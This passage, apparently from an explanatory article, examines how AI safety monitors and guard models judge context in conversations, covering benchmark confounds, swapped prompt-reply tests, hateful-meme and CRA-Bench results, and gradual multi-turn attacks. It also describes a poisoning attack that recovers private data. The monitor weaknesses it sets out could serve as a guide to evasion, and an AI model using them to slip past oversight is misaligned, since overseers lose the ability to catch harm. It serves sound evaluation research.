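In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attack, in which an outsider adds conversations to the data to expose someone else's. On their own copy of Clio, with artificial medical chats, they recovered private details in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system, partly because the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that impracticality is a weak guarantee, and that wider access gives more people a motive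 to try. They didn't test Anthropic's live system, so their result shows a weakness in the design but not how often an attack would succeed on that system.

The table compares the three monitoring designs for the 20-exchange conversation. For cost and data, Anthropic's exchange classifier belongs in the last column because it also reads the earlier conversation.

| | Per-message | Pairwise | Whole-conversation |
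|---|---|---|---|
| Text read | 6,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens, or 9,000 if it also scores prompts first | 63,000 tokens, or 6,000 with perfect caching |
| Delay when blocking | Time to read one message | Slightly longer, unless the prompt is in the cache | Grows with the conversation, much less with caching |
| False alarms | 40 chances; may flag safe replies to alarming prompts | 20 chances, or 40 if it also scores prompts first; an alarming prompt can still affect the score of a safe reply | 20 chances; one alarming message can cause repeated flags |
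| Data kept | One message until its score arrives | The prompt until the reply is complete | The conversation or a summary for as long as the user might continue |

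## How can one tell whether a monitor uses the context it is given?

One can change only the context and check whether the monitor's verdict changes when the correct verdict does. A monitor that receives a whole conversation may still base its verdict mainly on whether the conversation contains alarming words. Ordinary benchmarks seldom reveal this because most of their harmful examples contain such words.

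### High scores from surface cues

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models. WildGuard had the second-highest average F1, 0.85, but it wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 had a lower average F1, 0.78, but flagged only 5% of them.

The position of the evidence matters too. When the researchers put the harmful part of a prompt early and added harmless filler, the F1 scores of several guards fell sharply. This suggests they could also do poorly in long conversations, where the decisive fact, such as a medicine the user takes, may come near the beginning.

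Lek and colleagues also measured how often the prompt changed a verdict meant to be about the response alone. WildGuard's verdict changed in about 30% of cases, compared with 6% for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. They treat these changes as errors, but a monitor has to make some of them to detect harm that depends on the pairing. A monitor that ignored the prompt would score perfectly on this measure. The number of changed verdicts is therefore informative only if one knows which verdicts should have changed.

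Averages can also hide failures on the exchanges that matter most here. On *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.92 for English replies on general topics. But when the prompt was safe and the reply harmful, it mislabelled the exchange more than 99% of the time, often calling both texts safe. Part of that figure probably comes from a labelling rule that counted borderline prompts as safe and borderline replies as harmful. Still, an exchange like the one about the charcoal grill would fall into the group with safe prompts and harmful replies.

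### Swapping the partners

A stricter test pairs each of two prompts with each of two responses. For example, the parent with two bottles in the garage asks which one the children can have. In one version of the question, the first bottle holds a sports drink and the second holds windscreen washer fluid. In the other version, the contents are swapped.

| | "The first one" | "The second one" |
|---|---|---|
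| Sports drink first | safe | harmful |
| Washer fluid first | harmful | safe |

A response-only monitor has to give "The first one" the same verdict in both exchanges where it appears, so it gets one right and the other wrong. The same goes for "The second one", so the monitor always gets exactly two of the four exchanges right. A prompt-only monitor also always gets exactly two right.

A monitor that adds separate scores for the prompt and the response can get three of the four exchanges right. Suppose "washer fluid first" and "The second one" score 1 each, the other two texts score 0, and the monitor flags any total above 0.5. It catches both harmful exchanges but also flags one of the safe ones. No choice of separate scores can get all four right, because the exchanges follow the same pattern as the insulin questions.

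An accuracy of 75% is therefore possible without any sensitivity to the pairing. Let *x* be the share of such sets in which a monitor gets all four exchanges right. It gets at most three right in the others, so

accuracy ≤ *x* + 0.75(1 − *x*) = 0.75 + 0.25*x*.

An accuracy of 90% guarantees that the monitor solved at least 60% of the sets, but an accuracy of 80% guarantees only 20%. Reporting the share of sets solved is clearer. A monitor that flipped a coin for each exchange would solve one in 16.

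Ranking the exchanges shows even more plainly when a monitor only adds a prompt score to a response score. Each harmful exchange shares one text with each safe exchange, so the shared text's score doesn't affect which total is higher. If "The second one" scores higher than "The first one", the harmful exchange ranks above the safe one for the first question and below it for the second. Comparing exchanges that share a response also gives one win and one loss. The sum therefore wins exactly two of the four comparisons, counting ties as half, so its AUC within the set is always 0.5.

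A monitor might also fail because it lacks the knowledge that washer fluid is poisonous, or because its policy doesn't cover poisoning. A tester can check for both with an explicit reply, such as "The children can drink the washer fluid." If the monitor flags that reply but fails the swapped set, it more likely failed to connect the prompt and the response.

The swap is harder than cases like the tent example, where only one combination is dangerous, so a monitor that fails the bottle test might still catch the danger to the camper.

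### The precedent of hateful memes

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built a similar test for pictures with captions, described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). In their example, the caption "love the way you smell today" is pleasant over a picture of roses and insulting over a picture of a skunk. Annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make each hateful meme harmless. A classifier that relied on a suspicious picture or phrase alone would tend to flag the harmless version too.

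The collection had 10,000 memes, and half of those in the test set were hateful. The main results were:

| What the classifier used | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picture only (better of two) | 0.577 | 52.4% |
| Caption only | 0.690 | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 0.693 | 63.2% |
| Picture and caption together (best model) | 0.754 | 69.5% |
| People | not reported | 84.7% |

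Averaging the two scores worked barely better than using the caption score alone. Processing both parts together helped more, but the best model still did much worse than people.

The design is weaker than a full swap because it doesn't require a fourth meme in which both parts are different. Without that meme, adding separate scores for the image and the caption is enough to sort the other three. If the skunk and the original caption get one point each and the replacements get none, only the hateful meme scores 2. The test set also had only one altered version per hateful meme on average, so the image or caption alone sometimes still held a clue. Another 10% of the memes were hateful because of one part, nearly always the text. All this may help explain why captions alone were enough to beat chance.

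*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes the entry that came third among 3,173 participants in a later competition based on the collection. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the final test included new harmless memes chosen because VisualBERT, one of the original models, got them wrong. This made the test harder, but some of the added difficulty was specific to VisualBERT's weaknesses.

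Models have continued to improve at detecting hateful memes, and *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on three public collections. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that models using both picture and text consistently beat models using only one, on Facebook's collection and two others.

It also found a flaw in the usual control, which is to remove one input. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, did much better from the picture alone than from the caption alone, probably because it could still read the caption printed on the picture. Similarly, a chat monitor given only the reply can still learn the question if the reply restates it.

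Additional context can make a classifier worse, so developers can't assume that it helps. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 and GPT-4o on memes from X, 4chan and Weibo. Accuracy fell when the models also received the surrounding post. Newer models may handle the added context better.

### The same last message in two conversations

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to conversations in *Calling the Bluff*, writing 60 pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same message, but the earlier messages report or oppose something harmful in one dialogue and endorse it or recruit for it in the other. A monitor that ignored the earlier messages would give both dialogues the same verdict and get one wrong.

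The researchers trained and tested seven versions of small classifiers. Given the full dialogue, these classified both dialogues correctly in 0% to 3.3% of pairs. They flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues and only 38% to 58% of the harmful ones.

Flipping a coin for each dialogue would get about 25% of the pairs right. Ignoring the context would explain a score near zero, but it doesn't explain everything the classifiers did. The published rates make it possible to work out how the verdicts were distributed:

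| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs out of 60, across the seven versions |
|---|---:|
| Both right | 0–2 |
| Both flagged | 21–35 |
| Both passed | 17–27 |
| Both wrong | 5–12 |

In the last row, the classifier flagged the harmless dialogue and passed the harmful one. The context changed some verdicts, but nearly always in the wrong direction, possibly because people who report or oppose a crime tend to name it openly, while people who recruit for it use friendlier words. If the classifier scanned the context for alarming words, it would do worse with the context than without it.

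Yu and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, without independent review. Wrong labels can't explain the whole failure, because the classifiers would still have solved at most 12 of the 60 pairs if every label were reversed. Some final messages appear in more than one pair, so the set amounts to fewer than 60 independent tests. The classifiers were small, so the result gives little indication of how a large language model or a commercial guard would do.

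The same line of classifiers had an F1 of 0.93 at sorting a test set of 9,000 dialogues into five categories, such as gambling and violence. Harmless dialogues kept their category labels, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject, without detecting whether anyone in the dialogue meant harm.

### When counting turns is enough

A monitor can also score well on a test set by detecting something unrelated to harm. Mishra and colleagues, who defined accumulated harm, found an extreme case in a collection of 1,800 conversations based on CoSafe. All 750 conversations classed as gradual attacks had three user messages and the other 1,050 had one, so counting user messages was enough to get a perfect AUC of 1.

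Many of the 1,050 were direct requests for something harmful, so a monitor that correctly recognised them as harmful would lose points. This may be why GPT-4o-mini, which read the full text, had an AUC of only 0.659.

The team's first monitor had an AUC of 0.9999 on this collection. When they compared the same 750 attacks with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user messages, its AUC fell to 0.083. It usually ranked the ordinary chats above the attacks because it reacted to changes of subject, which are common in ordinary chats. With the threshold chosen on the CoSafe data, it flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in another sample.

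To remove this confound, Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, named after their term "conversational risk accumulation". Its first version has 600 harmful conversations and 600 harmless ones on matching topics, and each has eight user messages. Their monitor tracks three signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's original aim. It is 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ), where *e*₀ is an embedding of the aim and *e*ₜ an embedding of a summary at turn *t*.
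- **Accumulated information** measures how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation. Sensitive details count for more, and the score climbs faster as a profile nears completion.
- **Compliance** measures whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer, using the slope of the refusal rate over the last few turns.

The second signal suits cases like that of the man who asks about a woman's workplace and then her evening routine. The simplest version of the monitor adds the three signals with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and its AUC on CRA-Bench was only 0.598. A small neural network that tracked the signals and a few other features from turn to turn reached 0.993.

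Much of the network's advantage came from memorised wording. The conversations were built from a limited set of templates, and when the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them, the network's AUC fell to 0.829. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 both before and after paraphrasing.

Another test showed that matching length and topic hadn't removed every confound. The researchers trained the network on two types of attack and tested it on a third, in which the user gradually collects facts about a person. The AUC was 0.000, meaning the network scored every harmless conversation as more harmful than every harmful one. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the monitor's name detector found more names in them than in the harmful conversations, which were about invented people.

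### The monitors on human-written conversations

Mishra and colleagues then compared 750 human-written attacks with 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. In the table, the CRA-Bench results cover three types of attack for the team's own monitors and five for the two guards.

| Monitor | AUC on paraphrased CRA-Bench | AUC on human-written conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.569 | 0.063 |
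| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Network trained to ignore attack type | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.997 |

Qwen3Guard did best on human-written conversations. Llama Guard scored almost perfectly on CRA-Bench but clearly did worse on these conversations. The networks did well for models with only about 52,000 parameters, and they can score a conversation much faster.

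These results don't establish that any of the monitors connects one turn with another. The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections, so a monitor could separate them by subject or style. CRA-Bench has matched twins, but two of its five attack types include an openly harmful request, either after some role-play or between long harmless messages. A per-message monitor might catch those. The researchers gave the guards only full conversations, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done if given single messages.

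A high AUC also didn't guarantee that a monitor worked well at a fixed threshold. At the threshold set on CRA-Bench, the first network caught 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. For Qwen3Guard, the paper reports a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, which can't be right if its AUC is 0.997. If the false positive rate at that recall is *f*, the AUC can be at most 1 − 0.1*f*, so *f* can be at most about 3%.

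### What a sound test reports

A sound test needs matched controls, which are harmless examples that differ from the harmful ones only in how the prompt and reply relate. Before trusting these controls, researchers should test how well a classifier does from the reply alone, from the prompt alone and from simple features such as length. In a fully swapped set, all of these should score at chance. The reply-only classifier on DiaSafety scored well above chance, which suggested that the replies themselves contained clues to the label. For conversations, the controls should also include harmful requests that the model refused, as in Pramod and colleagues' study.

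Researchers should run the monitor with the context removed. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the monitor understood the context, as Llama Guard's poor verdicts on prompts without replies showed, so a fairer comparison is with a second monitor of the same size trained without the context. Researchers can also swap in the context from another conversation, which keeps the input in its usual form. If the swap changes the right answer but not the verdict, the monitor has missed the relation between the context and the text it is judging.

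The test should compare all versions at the same false positive rate, because the choice of threshold can change the results substantially. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of the attacks in the five-type version of CRA-Bench, their two networks flagged 80% and 100% of ordinary chats. When they set thresholds to flag at most 1% of 1,000 ordinary chats, the networks caught 64% and 100% of the attacks. The default threshold of 0.5 can also understate a monitor's performance. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, two guard models had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. If the monitor is meant to stop harm in progress, the test should also report whether the flag falls within the harm window.

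The harmless traffic used to set the threshold should resemble what the monitor will receive in use. Mishra and colleagues removed chats with unsafe keywords from their sample, so it contained few of the conversations most likely to cause false alarms. They also used the same 1,000 chats to choose the threshold and measure the false positive rate. A separate, unfiltered sample would give a more reliable figure. The swapped-partner test should then use the same threshold, because a monitor that gets every set right is still unusable if the threshold it needs would cause too many false alarms in real traffic.
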